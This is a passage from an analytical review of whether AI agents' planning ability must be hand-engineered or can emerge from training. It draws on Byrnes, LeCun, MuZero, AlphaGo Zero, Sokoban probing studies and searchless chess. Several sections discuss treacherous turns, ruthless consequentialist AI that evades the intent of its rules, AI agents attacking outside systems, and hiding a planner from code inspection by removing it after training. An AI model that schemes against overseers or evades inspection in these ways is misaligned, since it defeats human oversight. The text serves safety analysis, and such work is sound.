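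The objection that the problem is solved twice is weaker against planning than against learning, because gradient descent doesn't plan. It only makes small changes that improve the network's score, so a network that learns to look ahead does something the training procedure doesn't. The objection about incentives also applies to planning, since a network with enough stored answers gains little from working one out, as in the maze example.

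### Sorting, Fourier transforms and the cost of learned search

Byrnes's last argument was about speed, and he illustrated it with two standard algorithms. Quicksort sorts a list by picking one item, moving smaller items to one side of it and larger items to the other, and repeating this on each side. A fast Fourier transform finds the frequencies in a signal, such as a sound recording, by breaking one large calculation into many small ones. Quicksort mostly compares items and moves them around in memory, whereas the Fourier transform mostly multiplies and adds. Programmers write different code for each, so a compiler (the software that turns code into processor instructions) can find an efficient way to run each one.

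Trained networks with the same architecture, however, run almost the same sequence of operations, mostly matrix multiplications, whether they predict words or pixels. The numbers differ, but the compiler prepares code only for the architecture, not for what a particular network has learned to do. If training leads a network to sort a list, it has to do so by multiplying matrices, even though the chip has much faster ways to compare two numbers.

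Byrnes imagined two computers, one running quicksort and the other the Fourier transform. They could use identical low-level steps if both simulated the same universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, but both algorithms would become vastly slower. He also imagined the reverse, in which a "superintelligent compiler" detected that a network's weights were a convoluted imitation of computer memory and replaced them with the chip's real memory. The algorithm might then run a billion times faster.

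In the comments he applied this to planning. He thought an LSTM, an older type of network that updates its memory at every step, was so badly suited to the repeated predictions and bookkeeping of tree search that it would be orders of magnitude slower.

One commenter expected a much smaller overhead, guessing that it would be far less than tenfold for almost any useful algorithm. Developers can choose an architecture that suits the fastest available hardware, and the model can then learn during training to use the operations that the hardware does well.

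Neither of them measured the penalty, and it probably differs between parts of the search. Ordinary code is well suited to keeping a list of branches. But a program like MuZero uses most of its computation to predict and evaluate imagined positions with a neural network, which is already matrix multiplication. A network that learned to search could do this part efficiently and lose time mainly on keeping the list.

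Byrnes's argument also assumes that the search takes place inside the network. Language models can now write and run programs, which changes how much computation is needed. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 billion arithmetic operations for each token, or fragment of text, that it produces. Writing out a sorted list of 1,000 numbers itself would take at least 1,000 tokens, or 140 trillion operations. Quicksort needs roughly 10,000 comparisons, fewer by a factor of about ten billion. Byrnes's intuition was therefore right for a model that does all the work itself, but the same model could write a sorting program in about 100 tokens and then sort any number of lists at normal speed.

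The model could also write and run its own tree search for a problem that code can represent, such as finding the shortest delivery route. The planner would be real software, but no human would have written it, so developers who checked their own source code beforehand would not find it. This works less well for schemes that involve people, because no short program can predict how a supervisor will react to a suspicious email. The model would have to make each prediction itself, which is slow. A human-written planner that relied on the same model for its predictions would be slowed in the same way, so it would have little advantage here.

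### What short-term feedback rewards

Another argument for engineering is that the feedback an agent gets in training may not favour planning. Training reinforces whatever behaviour earned reward. If reward arrives soon after each action, a simple reaction may earn as much as a long plan, in which case training would not replace it with anything more elaborate.

Common training methods add to this effect by discounting later rewards. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 1 per cent, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1 per cent of an immediate one. An agent trained this way gains almost nothing from a plan whose reward comes that late. Developers can instead give a single reward at the end of a long task, but after 1,000 decisions the agent then learns only whether it succeeded, not which decisions mattered. Programmers who write a planner can simply make it look further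 ahead.

This is a good reason to expect training to produce short plans before long ones, but a weaker reason to expect long plans never to appear. Customers want agents that finish long tasks, so developers have a motive to reward the final result even when this is inefficient. If the agent starts as a language model that already succeeds occasionally, training has successes to reinforce. A method learned on short problems may also work on longer ones, just as a search routine for a 25-square maze works unchanged on 2,500 squares. Whether a network's version of the routine would work on much longer problems is an empirical question.

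Short-term feedback may affect an agent's goals as well as its skill. An agent trained on hour-long tasks might be able to plan a year ahead but have no goals that far ahead. It would then have no motive for a treacherous turn. Developers could not rely on this if they later trained the agent on longer projects.

### Evolution and the brain

Evolution shows that a process without foresight can produce planners, but it is an imperfect counterexample to the argument about feedback. Natural selection acts on whole lives, so it can favour a habit of storing food in autumn that helps an animal survive months later.

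Evolving intelligence also takes an enormous amount of computation. *What role should evolutionary analogies play in understanding AI takeoff speeds?* (2021) reports an estimate by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that evolution from the earliest animals to modern humans took about 10⁴¹ arithmetic operations. The largest AI training runs at the end of 2021 used about 10²⁴, or 10¹⁷ times fewer. The post treats the evolutionary figure as an upper bound, because natural selection is an inefficient way to produce intelligence. Cotra gave this method only 10 per cent of the weight in her forecast.

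There is also a selection effect, which Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have analysed. Observers can exist only where intelligence has evolved, so humans would observe their own existence even if it had been a freak accident. Complex learning and memory in separate lineages of animals are better evidence of how hard intelligence was to evolve, since humans could have existed even if some of those lineages had not developed these abilities.

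Byrnes did not dispute that evolution designed the brain. He disputed that AI developers would work in the same way, and proposed that the human genome corresponds to the code that programmers write. On this analogy, learning during a lifetime corresponds to training and an adult corresponds to the trained agent. Engineers take the place of evolution. He pointed out that the genome holds less than a gigabyte, while the neocortex has more than 100 trillion synapses, so people must learn nearly all their knowledge after birth. (He later added that the number of synapses does not translate directly into an amount of stored information, though he thought the conclusion survived.)

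The engineer George Hotz, writing as geohot (2024) in *where the bitter lesson ends*, began from a similar comparison, arguing that human DNA contains no reference to traffic cones, so the code of a self-driving car shouldn't either. But he then asked why programmers should hand-code what is in the DNA when they could evolve a driving agent. Like Byrnes, Pope rejected evolution as a model for AI training in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, but he was arguing against the prediction that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead. Someone can therefore accept Byrnes's criticism of the analogy without concluding that planning has to be engineered.

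The genome analogy supports a human-written planner only if the genome specifies how to plan. It might instead specify a general learning system with memory and rewards, from which planning develops during childhood. The analogy would then support learned planning.

Sharkey's appeal to the brain rests on this second possibility. He cited a 2018 paper in which Jane Wang and colleagues proposed that the brain's dopamine system slowly trains the prefrontal cortex, which then runs a faster learning procedure of its own. They tested the idea in simulations with a recurrent network trained by a model-free method.

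One of their tests was the two-step task, which psychologists use to distinguish habit from planning. Suppose that choosing left usually leads to room A and choosing right usually leads to room B. Once, the agent chooses left, ends up in B by a rare accident and finds a reward. An agent that merely repeats successful actions will choose left again, while one that uses a model of the task will choose right, because right is the more reliable way to reach B. The trained network behaved like an agent that uses a model.

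This is evidence that model-free training can produce behaviour that looks model-based. But the task is short enough that a network can pass it without looking ahead, by learning the rule "switch after a rare accident that brings a reward". The network is also only a simulated stand-in for the brain. Real prefrontal cortex grows within a brain whose layout evolution has already shaped, and Byrnes thinks human planning comes from reinforcement learning and model-based planning algorithms built into the brain.

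People also learn planning techniques from parents and teachers, such as working backwards from a deadline or asking what an opponent will do next. Byrnes acknowledged that people can learn strategies that improve their later learning, for example in a course on how to study, but he attributed the learning itself to an innate algorithm. Shah thought this was the wrong level of description and that schools and practice exercises amount to a new kind of learning.

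If human planning is largely cultural, a language model trained on human writing has access to much of it, and no engineer has to supply it. Byrnes himself remarked that early humans had no culture full of ideas to learn from, a problem AGI programmers do not face. But learning a technique is only part of planning, since a child who has learned to ask what an opponent will do next still has to work out the answer.

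### LeCun's case for an explicit planner

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a detailed design for an engineered planner in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The design has several modules. One estimates the present state of the world, a world model predicts the state that each action would lead to, and a cost module scores how undesirable a state is. Designers fix part of the cost, and training supplies another part that predicts future cost. To plan T steps ahead, the system solves a problem of this form:

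choose a₀, …, a_T₋₁ to minimise C(s₁) + … + C(s_T), where sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

Here s is a state, a is an action, f is the world model and C is the cost. The system starts by guessing the whole sequence of actions. If f and C are smooth functions, it can calculate how a small change to each action would affect the total cost. It adjusts all the actions to lower the cost and repeats this until the cost stops falling. It then carries out the first action and plans again from the new state.

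For a robot arm reaching for a cup, the planner might minimize the distance between the hand and the cup. Its first guess might send the hand too far left, and each round of adjustment would bring the planned movement closer to the cup. Tree search is awkward here because it would have to reduce an unlimited range of movements to a short list of options. LeCun allowed for other search methods where the functions are not smooth.

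The system in this design learns its world model, but humans write the planning procedure, so the planner is built in. The design also includes a fast mode, in which a network chooses actions without using the world model. The system can train this network on the results of its planning, so that a skill that at first required planning becomes automatic.

LeCun has also argued that language models are badly suited to planning because they produce text one token at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each. He thinks the small chance of error at each token compounds over a long answer. But a model can sometimes recover from errors by checking its work in writing, and it can spend more computation on a hard problem by writing more tokens.

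LeCun's case is stronger for physical action, which involves continuous movement that text describes poorly. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta to found a company that would build systems with world models and planning. His move is evidence of what some developers will choose to build, but it does not show that training cannot produce a planner. LeCun expects his design to be easier to control, but Byrnes has written that it has an unsolved alignment problem.

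### Byrnes's position in 2026

By 2025 Byrnes was applying his view to language models. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he estimated that more than 95 per cent of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance focus on these models. He disagreed with this focus because he did not expect language models to scale to artificial superintelligence (ASI). He expected ASI to come from brain-like AGI, which nobody had yet invented. Still, he wrote in *Foom & Doom 2* that many of the reasons for feeling good about current language models were becoming less applicable.

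Byrnes set out the underlying argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* in February 2026, before AI agents attacked outside computer systems that summer. The argument starts from impressive feats, such as founding an innovative company and running it for years. An AI that acted at random would almost never manage this, so something must explain how it finds the right actions. Byrnes thought only two explanations work in practice.

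An AI's abilities can come from imitation or from consequentialism. In imitation, developers train the AI to predict what a skilled human would do, and the AI then does it. In consequentialism, the AI has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them. Byrnes attributed the abilities of present language models almost entirely to imitation, and cited studies suggesting that reinforcement learning adds relatively little to them. A 2026 interview with Byrnes likewise describes later training as a "thin layer" of consequentialism.

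Byrnes regarded consequentialism as ruthless by default, because a search for whatever achieves an objective will also find ways around the objective's intended meaning. For example, a rule against lying becomes a rule against getting caught lying. Imitation avoids this by default because the people being imitated are mostly not ruthless, but Byrnes thought it could not take an AI far beyond what humans have already done.

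Byrnes imagined putting millions of language models in a sealed box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans in a comparable position invented language, science and industry without outside training data. He thought language models as we know them could not do the same. They would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, and if they kept whatever seemed right, their errors would build up. He argued that a selection method reliable enough to work for centuries would have to depend on consequences, and that the influence of the original human data would fade over time.

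A commenter objected that humans invent things, so a good enough imitation of humans would too, and that it might also inherit human social instincts and so avoid ruthlessness. Byrnes replied that language models imitate the results of learning better than the process. He said they can imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics. But he did not think they could imitate how Joe changes over the month well enough to apply it to a subject absent from their training data. The same dispute arose in 2021 over in-context learning in much less capable models. The commenter also noted that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language models' training, which should make Byrnes less certain that imitation explains their abilities.

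Byrnes concluded that ASI could arrive in two ways. Either language models will continue to depend on imitation, fall short of ASI and give way to a new paradigm based on consequentialism, or someone will modify them to use the full power of consequentialism. He expected the first but said the difference hardly mattered for his argument, since both lead to ruthless systems by default. He was not completely confident that language models would fall short, and thought they could pose a risk of catastrophe even if they did.

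In his 2026 post, Byrnes names model-based planning algorithms and reinforcement learning as the two main sources of consequentialism. The second source is hard to reconcile with his 2023 hunch that a system needs a human-written affordance for planning before it can carry out a treacherous turn. Developers can train a language model by reinforcement learning without writing any planner into the code. If enough of this training can produce the consequentialism Byrnes fears, Future Company X could build a dangerous system with no planning procedure in its source code.

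Byrnes could still defend the hunch, because the search he describes might happen either during training or while the agent acts. Reinforcement learning searches during training, by trying actions and strengthening those that earn reward, and the resulting agent may then act from habit. A treacherous turn needs an agent that searches while it acts, in a situation it has not practised. Byrnes could accept that reinforcement learning makes language models ruthless in familiar tasks and still doubt that it makes them good at planning in unfamiliar ones.

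## Game-playing systems with and without a built-in planner

In games, researchers can test how much a planner helps during training and during play. They can switch the planner off in either phase, keep the rest of the system as similar as possible, and measure how much worse the agent plays.

### AlphaGo Zero with and without its search

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. Its neural network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, combined this network with a hand-written Monte Carlo tree search. For each move in the tree, the search stores the network's probability P, the number of visits so far N, and the average value Q of the positions explored beyond it. The program repeats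 the first three of these steps many times before it takes the fourth:

1. From the current position, it follows the moves with the highest Q + U, where the bonus U is proportional to P / (1 + N).
2. When it reaches a position that is new to the tree, it adds the position and runs the network on it once.
3. It carries the network's estimate back along the line, adding one to each N and updating each Q.
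4. It chooses a move, favouring those with the highest N.

The bonus makes the search selective. If the network gives move A a probability of 60 per cent and move B 10 per cent, A's bonus starts six times as large as B's, but the two bonuses are equal after five visits to A. If the positions beyond A look bad by then, the search turns to B.

AlphaGo Zero also uses the search to train the network. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to those of the search, and its estimate of the winner comes closer to the actual result. The search usually picks stronger moves than the network would alone, so training the network to match the search tends to improve it. The improved network then makes the next round of search stronger.

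Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero over 40 days and 29 million games, then entered both the full program and its network alone, without search, in a tournament. They measured strength on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75 per cent of games. The full program, searching for five seconds per move, reached 5,185, and the network alone, playing its most probable move, reached 3,055. Taken literally, the standard Elo formula implies that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

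The bare network was still a strong player, rated within 89 Elo points of AlphaGo Fan, which used search to beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. This fits Garfinkel's guess that a network might match a person at Go without looking ahead, although this network had learned from a planner throughout its training.

### Removing the planner from MuZero

AlphaGo Zero's search needs the rules of Go to work out which position each move leads to. MuZero has to learn a substitute for those rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes the three functions it learns. The first turns what the agent observes into a set of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward. The third takes a hidden state and predicts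 which actions are promising and how much reward will follow.

MuZero's hidden state is trained only to support accurate predictions of rewards, values and good actions, so it doesn't have to look like the board. Its hand-written tree search works much like AlphaGo Zero's. MuZero matched AlphaZero, the version of AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess and shogi, even though only AlphaZero is given the rules.

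Searching during play helped MuZero much more in Go than in Atari games. In Go, it kept improving with up to ten seconds of search per move, although its training searches took about a tenth of a second. In Atari games, the benefit was small and levelled off at around 100 simulations. MuZero played well even when it chose actions from the network alone, which Schrittwieser and colleagues took to suggest that the network had learned to "internalise the benefits of search".

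A version trained on the Atari game Ms. Pacman by a standard model-free method, without any search, learned more slowly than the version with search and ended with a much lower score. Because the experiment both changed the learning method and removed the search, it could not show which stage of search mattered.

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated the stages in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*. They tested MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, Go on a small board, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and controlling simulated bodies. They scored each version from 0 (a random agent) to 100 (full MuZero).

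| Where the agent used deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere, though it looked one step ahead to compute what to learn | 46.7 |
| To compute what the network should learn | 68.5 |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7 |
| For both purposes during training | 90.3 |
| For both purposes during training, and in the final test | 100 |

Search during training accounts for most of the improvement. It gives the network better moves to imitate and leads the agent into situations that arise from good play, so it can learn from them. Search during the final test added little on most tasks, but it was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, a task that involves swinging a jointed pendulum upright.

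Shallow planning was often enough. When Hamrick and colleagues limited search during training to two steps ahead, the networks still performed reasonably well, even in Sokoban and Go. They concluded that many popular test environments may not require sophisticated reasoning. Planning while acting may therefore have helped little because the tests were easy, and harder tasks could be more like Go, where it helped more, than like Atari.

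Hamrick and colleagues also found that planning can work poorly in unfamiliar situations. When they gave trained agents far more search than usual, the median score fell by 4.7 points, possibly because small errors in the learned model accumulated. When they replaced the tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn instead of favouring those the network rates highly, performance collapsed, even with a perfect simulator in place of the learned model. This was probably because the network's value estimates were wrong for actions the agent rarely took. In a simplified Pac-Man game with new mazes, search helped a little, but much less than training on those mazes would have.

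A human-written planner gives an agent a procedure for comparing possible futures, but the agent's judgement of each future comes from training and can be wrong in unfamiliar situations. Adding tree search to an agent would not give it sound judgement about an unprecedented scheme. This weakens the idea that a human-written planner is what makes an agent capable of a treacherous turn.

### An agent with no planner at either stage

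In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked how far an agent could get with no planner involved in training or acting. Their Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) has no search procedure or world model in its code. It stacks D layers of memory and runs through the whole stack N times (N "ticks") before every move. The main version, DRC(3,3), has three layers and three ticks, so information can pass through nine layers of computation before the agent acts. The memory carries over to the next move.

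Guez and colleagues used behaviour to judge whether an agent was planning. They expected a planning agent to handle new situations, learn from limited data and benefit from extra thinking time. Sokoban is a good test because the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The table shows how many unseen puzzles each design solved early in training and at the end.

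| Design | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet, a deep network without memory | 14% | 96% |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
| I2A, which simulates possible futures | 21% | 84% |
| ATreeC, a network shaped like a search tree | 1% | 57% |
| VIN, a network modelled on a classical planning method | 12% | 56% |

The DRC outperformed all three designs with built-in planning machinery, but the comparison has weaknesses. I2A's developers had originally reported 90 per cent under somewhat different conditions, and none of the three has a search as powerful as MuZero's. Bush and colleagues cite later work in which the DRC also beat MuZero at Sokoban, but MuZero solved 97 per cent of puzzles in Hamrick and colleagues' experiments, so the difference may be small. The ordinary convolutional network solved 92 per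 cent of puzzles, which suggests that an agent can solve most of them without much planning.

The DRC's results on unfamiliar puzzles are more telling. When trained on only 10,000 different puzzles, DRC(3,3) did 6.5 percentage points worse on new puzzles than on familiar ones. For DRC(1,1), a smaller version with one layer and one tick, the difference was 33.5 points. DRC(3,3) also lost only 3.5 per cent of its performance when given puzzles with seven boxes after training on four, whereas I2A had lost 34 per cent in the same test. Stored answers would be unlikely to work this well on new puzzles.

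To test whether extra thinking time helps, Guez and colleagues made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a puzzle. With the delay, the DRC solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty puzzles, while a simpler network with memory did not improve. A replication, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), found that this benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. It then kept growing on hard puzzles but shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the agent had learned to solve those without a delay.

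Model-free training can produce an agent that makes better decisions when it has more computation, but the 5 per cent gain from ten extra steps is far smaller than AlphaGo Zero's gain from search. On the hardest puzzles, a DRC with nine layers and one tick solved 80 per cent in under 48 minutes. A hand-written tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94 per cent, but took ten hours. This shows that a hand-written search can keep solving more puzzles over hours of computation, which nobody has shown for the DRC, though it doesn't show which method would solve more in equal time.

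### Chess without search

Chess offers a different test, because a network can learn from the evaluations of a program that searches. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues took positions from ten million human games and had the chess engine Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. They trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these 15 billion estimates. To play, the network rates every legal move and picks the one with the highest rating, without exploring the opponent's replies.

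The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 against people in fast online games, but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggested several reasons for the gap, including that people resign lost games while programs play on, and that programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. In their own tournament, Stockfish scored 2,711 with the same thinking time it had used to label the data, about 400 points more than the network.

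The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. The training data gave every forced win a score of 100 per cent, so the network could not distinguish a win in three moves from a win in five. It also had no memory of its earlier moves, so it might start one winning sequence, switch to another and eventually draw. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by letting Stockfish choose when all the top moves looked winning. Their "searchless" player therefore relied on a built-in planner at the end of some games.

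Later work has produced stronger networks. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (*Chessformer*, 2026) designed a network around the geometry of the board. Without search, it scored 2,466 in a tournament where the network of Ruoss and colleagues scored 2,299, and it used about a third of the computation. It learned from games played by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source relative of AlphaZero that searched 600 positions before each move. When Monroe and colleagues put their network inside Leela and restored the search, the engine gained more than 100 points and beat Stockfish in the final of a knockout tournament. The strongest engines still search, with Stockfish rated 3,652 and Leela 3,444 in April 2026 (*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, 2026).

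A good network without search can match a weaker one that does a modest amount of search. *CHSM8* (2026) reports that a rival chess network gained about 310 points from search but took 30 times as long per move. With search, it played about as well as the paper's own networks did without it.

### Search outside and inside a language model

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek et al., 2024) compared two ways of adding search to a single model. The DeepMind researchers trained a model with a language model's architecture, but only on text records of games. It can list the legal moves, estimate the value of each and write out the position that follows a move.

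In external search, a human-written program runs Monte Carlo tree search and calls the model to supply these predictions. The model's chess rating was 2,923 without search, 2,988 with 100 simulations and 3,209 with 2,000. (The figures with search are approximate, since the system was too slow to play at the speed for which the rating scale was designed.)

In internal search, the model writes the search tree itself in a single response. Schultz and colleagues turned search trees into text and trained the model further on them. It learned to list a few promising moves, work out the resulting positions, consider the replies and then choose. In one example, it first preferred a weaker move but found the only winning one after looking one step further along its three best lines. It played better when they asked for a larger tree.

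Internal search falls between built-in and learned planning. The code that runs the model contains no planner, but people designed the search procedure and trained the model on many examples of it. The experiment shows that a trained network can carry out a search, but it can't show that ordinary training would lead a network to develop one.

### Planning in training and planning in action

The next table compares several systems with and without search during play. The figures for AlphaZero and Leela come from Ruoss and colleagues, and the last row comes from *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026). The rating scales differ, so most of the numbers are comparable only within a row.

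| System | Network alone | With search | Search per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | 3,055 | 5,185 | 5 seconds |
| AlphaZero, chess | 1,777 | 2,470 | 400 simulations |
| Leela Chess Zero, chess | 2,292 | 2,858 | 400 simulations |
| Schultz and colleagues' model, chess | 2,923 | 3,209 | 2,000 simulations |
| 2026 self-play program, chess | 1,658 | 3,251 | 100,000 searches |

Search improved every system, though with diminishing returns. In the 2026 program, the last tenfold increase in search added only 137 of the 1,593 points. Every network in the table learned from a planner, either through its own searches or from Stockfish's evaluations. The middle column therefore shows how well the networks play without a planner, but it doesn't cover agents that also trained without one, such as the DRC.

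A planner may be necessary to produce good training data but unnecessary once training is over. This is a problem for the engineers of Byrnes's Future Company X, who could train an agent with tree search and then remove the search before release. The released code would contain no planner, but the agent would keep much of the skill that planning had produced. An inspection would have to cover the training process as well as the released code.

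It is less clear that such an agent could plan something new, because it might have learned either to look ahead or only a very large number of good habits. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) reports that training a chess network on a fixed set of outside positions improved its tactics in puzzles, but its strength over whole games collapsed. This suggests that an agent that chooses individual moves well may still handle a long sequence badly.

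Imitation also limits how capable a system can become. Ruoss and colleagues pointed out that their method needs a strong planner to imitate and is unlikely to do much better than that planner. To produce a dangerous schemer by imitation, developers would first need a planner that was already good at scheming. AlphaGo Zero's method does not have this limit, because the search and the network keep improving each other. But it needs an automatic way to tell who won and a setting where the system can lose millions of times without causing harm.

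### What board games and puzzles leave out

The rules of a board game make planning unusually reliable because they determine exactly which position each move will produce, however far ahead AlphaGo Zero searches. An agent that schemed against its developers would have to predict people without an exact simulator of their behaviour. Errors that lowered MuZero's score by a few points in a small game could ruin a plan with hundreds of steps. Go and chess players can also see the whole board, whereas a treacherous turn depends on what the overseers don't know. Schrittwieser and colleagues noted that MuZero does not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker.

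The episodes are also short. Guez and colleagues stopped each Sokoban puzzle after 120 steps and started the next one afresh. An agent in this setting can't gain anything by behaving well now in order to act in a later episode, so its score doesn't measure whether it could wait for months. The evidence on built-in planners has the same gap, since AlphaGo Zero never had to plan beyond the end of a game.

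A game's rules fix the goal, and a chess engine can score almost any position along the way. Schultz and colleagues described how to design good value estimates for general conversation as an open question. An agent pursuing a long scheme in the real world would face a similar problem, because it would have to set its own intermediate goals and judge its progress without a reliable score.

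## What researchers find inside game-playing networks

An agent can make the same moves from habit or foresight, so researchers can't tell from its game score whether it looks ahead. Instead, they examine the network's activations, the temporary numbers it computes for each position, and then change them to find out which ones affect its choices.

Bush and colleagues derived a test from each of their three conditions for planning. If an agent forms plans, a researcher should be able to read from its activations what it will do many steps later. If it evaluates those plans, bad ones should improve or disappear before the agent acts on them. If the plans guide its behaviour, altering a plan should change what the agent does.

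### Probes and interventions

The usual tool for reading activations is a linear probe, a very simple classifier. It takes a list of activations g and computes a score for each possible answer k:

score(k) = wₖ · g

For each possible answer, the probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. It then gives the answer with the highest score. Researchers fit the weights to examples where they already know the right answer.

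A probe can be accurate without showing that a network plans. The probe might compute the answer from raw information about the board, even if the network never does. Researchers guard against this by keeping the probe small and comparing it with another probe given only the board. A network may also hold information that it never uses. To test whether it uses the information, researchers change the activations while the network is running and check whether its behaviour changes as they predicted.

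### The plans of a Sokoban agent

Bush and colleagues trained a DRC agent with three layers and three ticks per move for 250 million steps, using a model-free method. They guessed that it would plan in terms of individual squares, so they probed for two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The possible answers for each are up, down, left, right and never.

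Both facts depend on what the agent does later, so the board doesn't show them, and the researchers could label the squares only after each episode had ended. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on another 1,000. The smallest probes used only a layer's 32 activations for a single square and, with five possible answers, had 160 weights.

The right answer for most squares is "never", so a probe could be accurate most of the time by always predicting "never". Bush and colleagues therefore used a score that gives all five answers equal weight. Their probes did far better on this score than comparison probes given only the board. Giving a probe the activations of neighbouring squares as well made little difference, so the network seems to store its prediction for each square at that square's own position. When the predictions are drawn as arrows on the board, they form mostly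 connected routes from boxes to targets, sometimes with an arrow missing.

The arrows change in ways that suggest the agent evaluates its plans. In one level, the agent first planned an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it changed which target it would push a box to. It also adapted its plans when walls appeared or disappeared during a level, which never happened in training. These are selected examples, so they are weaker evidence than the probe scores. In a more systematic test, the agent had to stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks of computation. During those ticks, the plans that the probes decoded became steadily better predictions of what the agent later did.

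For the third test, Bush and colleagues edited the plans. To mark a square as "never", they added the probe's own weights for that answer to the square's activations:

g′ = g + w(never)

This raises the probe's score for "never" at that square. If the agent uses the same information, it should plan to avoid the square. The researchers designed 25 levels with a short and a long walking route, and 25 with a short and a long route for a box. Flipping and rotating these gave 200 levels of each type. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers marked that route "never", added an arrow at the start of the long one, and counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the experiment with random weights of similar size.

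| Layer edited | Long walking route | Same, with random weights | Long box route | Same, with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent did much of the rerouting itself. The researchers supplied only the start of the long route, and in the published examples the decoded plan then extended along the rest of it. This is harder to explain as a set of separate reactions to individual squares. The random edits used as controls sometimes worked too, and their success varied widely from one set of weights to another, so the controls are noisy. The edits also moved boxes less reliably than they moved the agent.

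Bush and colleagues also traced when the plans appeared by saving a copy of the agent after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. Copies whose plans the probes could decode well also solved more levels when given extra time to think. This is only a correlation, but it connects the internal plans to the behaviour that first made people suspect planning.

The agent's procedure looked to them like a parallel search from both ends, with several routes growing at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, until they meet. They based this description on watching the arrows, and it has proved hard to reproduce. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked them whether it plans, but withheld the published findings. The group recovered 75.8 per cent of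 those findings on average, mostly the ones from probing, but not the search from both ends. The replication isn't fully independent, because Chung worked on both studies and the 2025 paper may have been in the language models' training data, although another system built on one of the same models recovered only 6.1 per cent.

### Walking in circles to gain time

Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, studied a similar network at about the same time. For *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, they trained a DRC with about 1.3 million weights and tested their probes on the hardest standard levels instead of levels they had designed themselves. Their probe for box movements predicted at least 90 per cent of them 50 steps ahead.

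Interventions were less effective on these levels. Editing a box's planned direction changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3 per cent of cases, and editing the agent's own direction did so in 7.1 per cent. Some of the requested moves would have made the puzzle unsolvable, and the agent tended to resist those. When the researchers counted an edit as successful if any of the other directions worked without an obvious deadlock, the figures rose to 82.5 and 20.7 per cent. When they stopped intervening, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it. The researchers suspected that editing a single square left contradictory information on the other squares.

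They also noticed that the agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box. Each step costs a little reward, so this looks like a mistake that training should have removed. The researchers proposed instead that the agent was gaining time to finish its plan, and they found several kinds of evidence for this:

- Most circles began in the first five steps of a level, when one wrong push can do the most damage.
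- On hard levels, the agent's plan was worse than usual when a circle began, and it improved about 60 per cent faster per step during the circle than at other times.
- Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early circles.
- When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels.

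They also trained new agents that could choose to stand still, with a smaller penalty than for moving. The smaller that penalty was, the more often the agents stood still and the less they walked in circles. Training had produced an agent that spends more time planning when its plan is poor, though no one had designed a way for it to do so.

The extra time helped the agent avoid greedy moves. On levels that it could solve only with six waiting steps, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early when it didn't get them, which could block the other boxes.

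The FAR.AI researchers concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search in the sense of generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They could not find a value for each plan in the agent's activations. The amount of thinking a level required also didn't match the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

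### How the network builds and prunes a path

A probe shows what information a network holds but not how the network produced it. A later FAR.AI paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explained part of this process by examining the weights of the same network. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. The paper found that 59 of these store planned paths. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means that a box there will move right.

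Some channels store moves for later. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the second move until the first is done, and the network then transfers it to a short-term channel. The plan therefore includes some information about the order of moves as well as their location.

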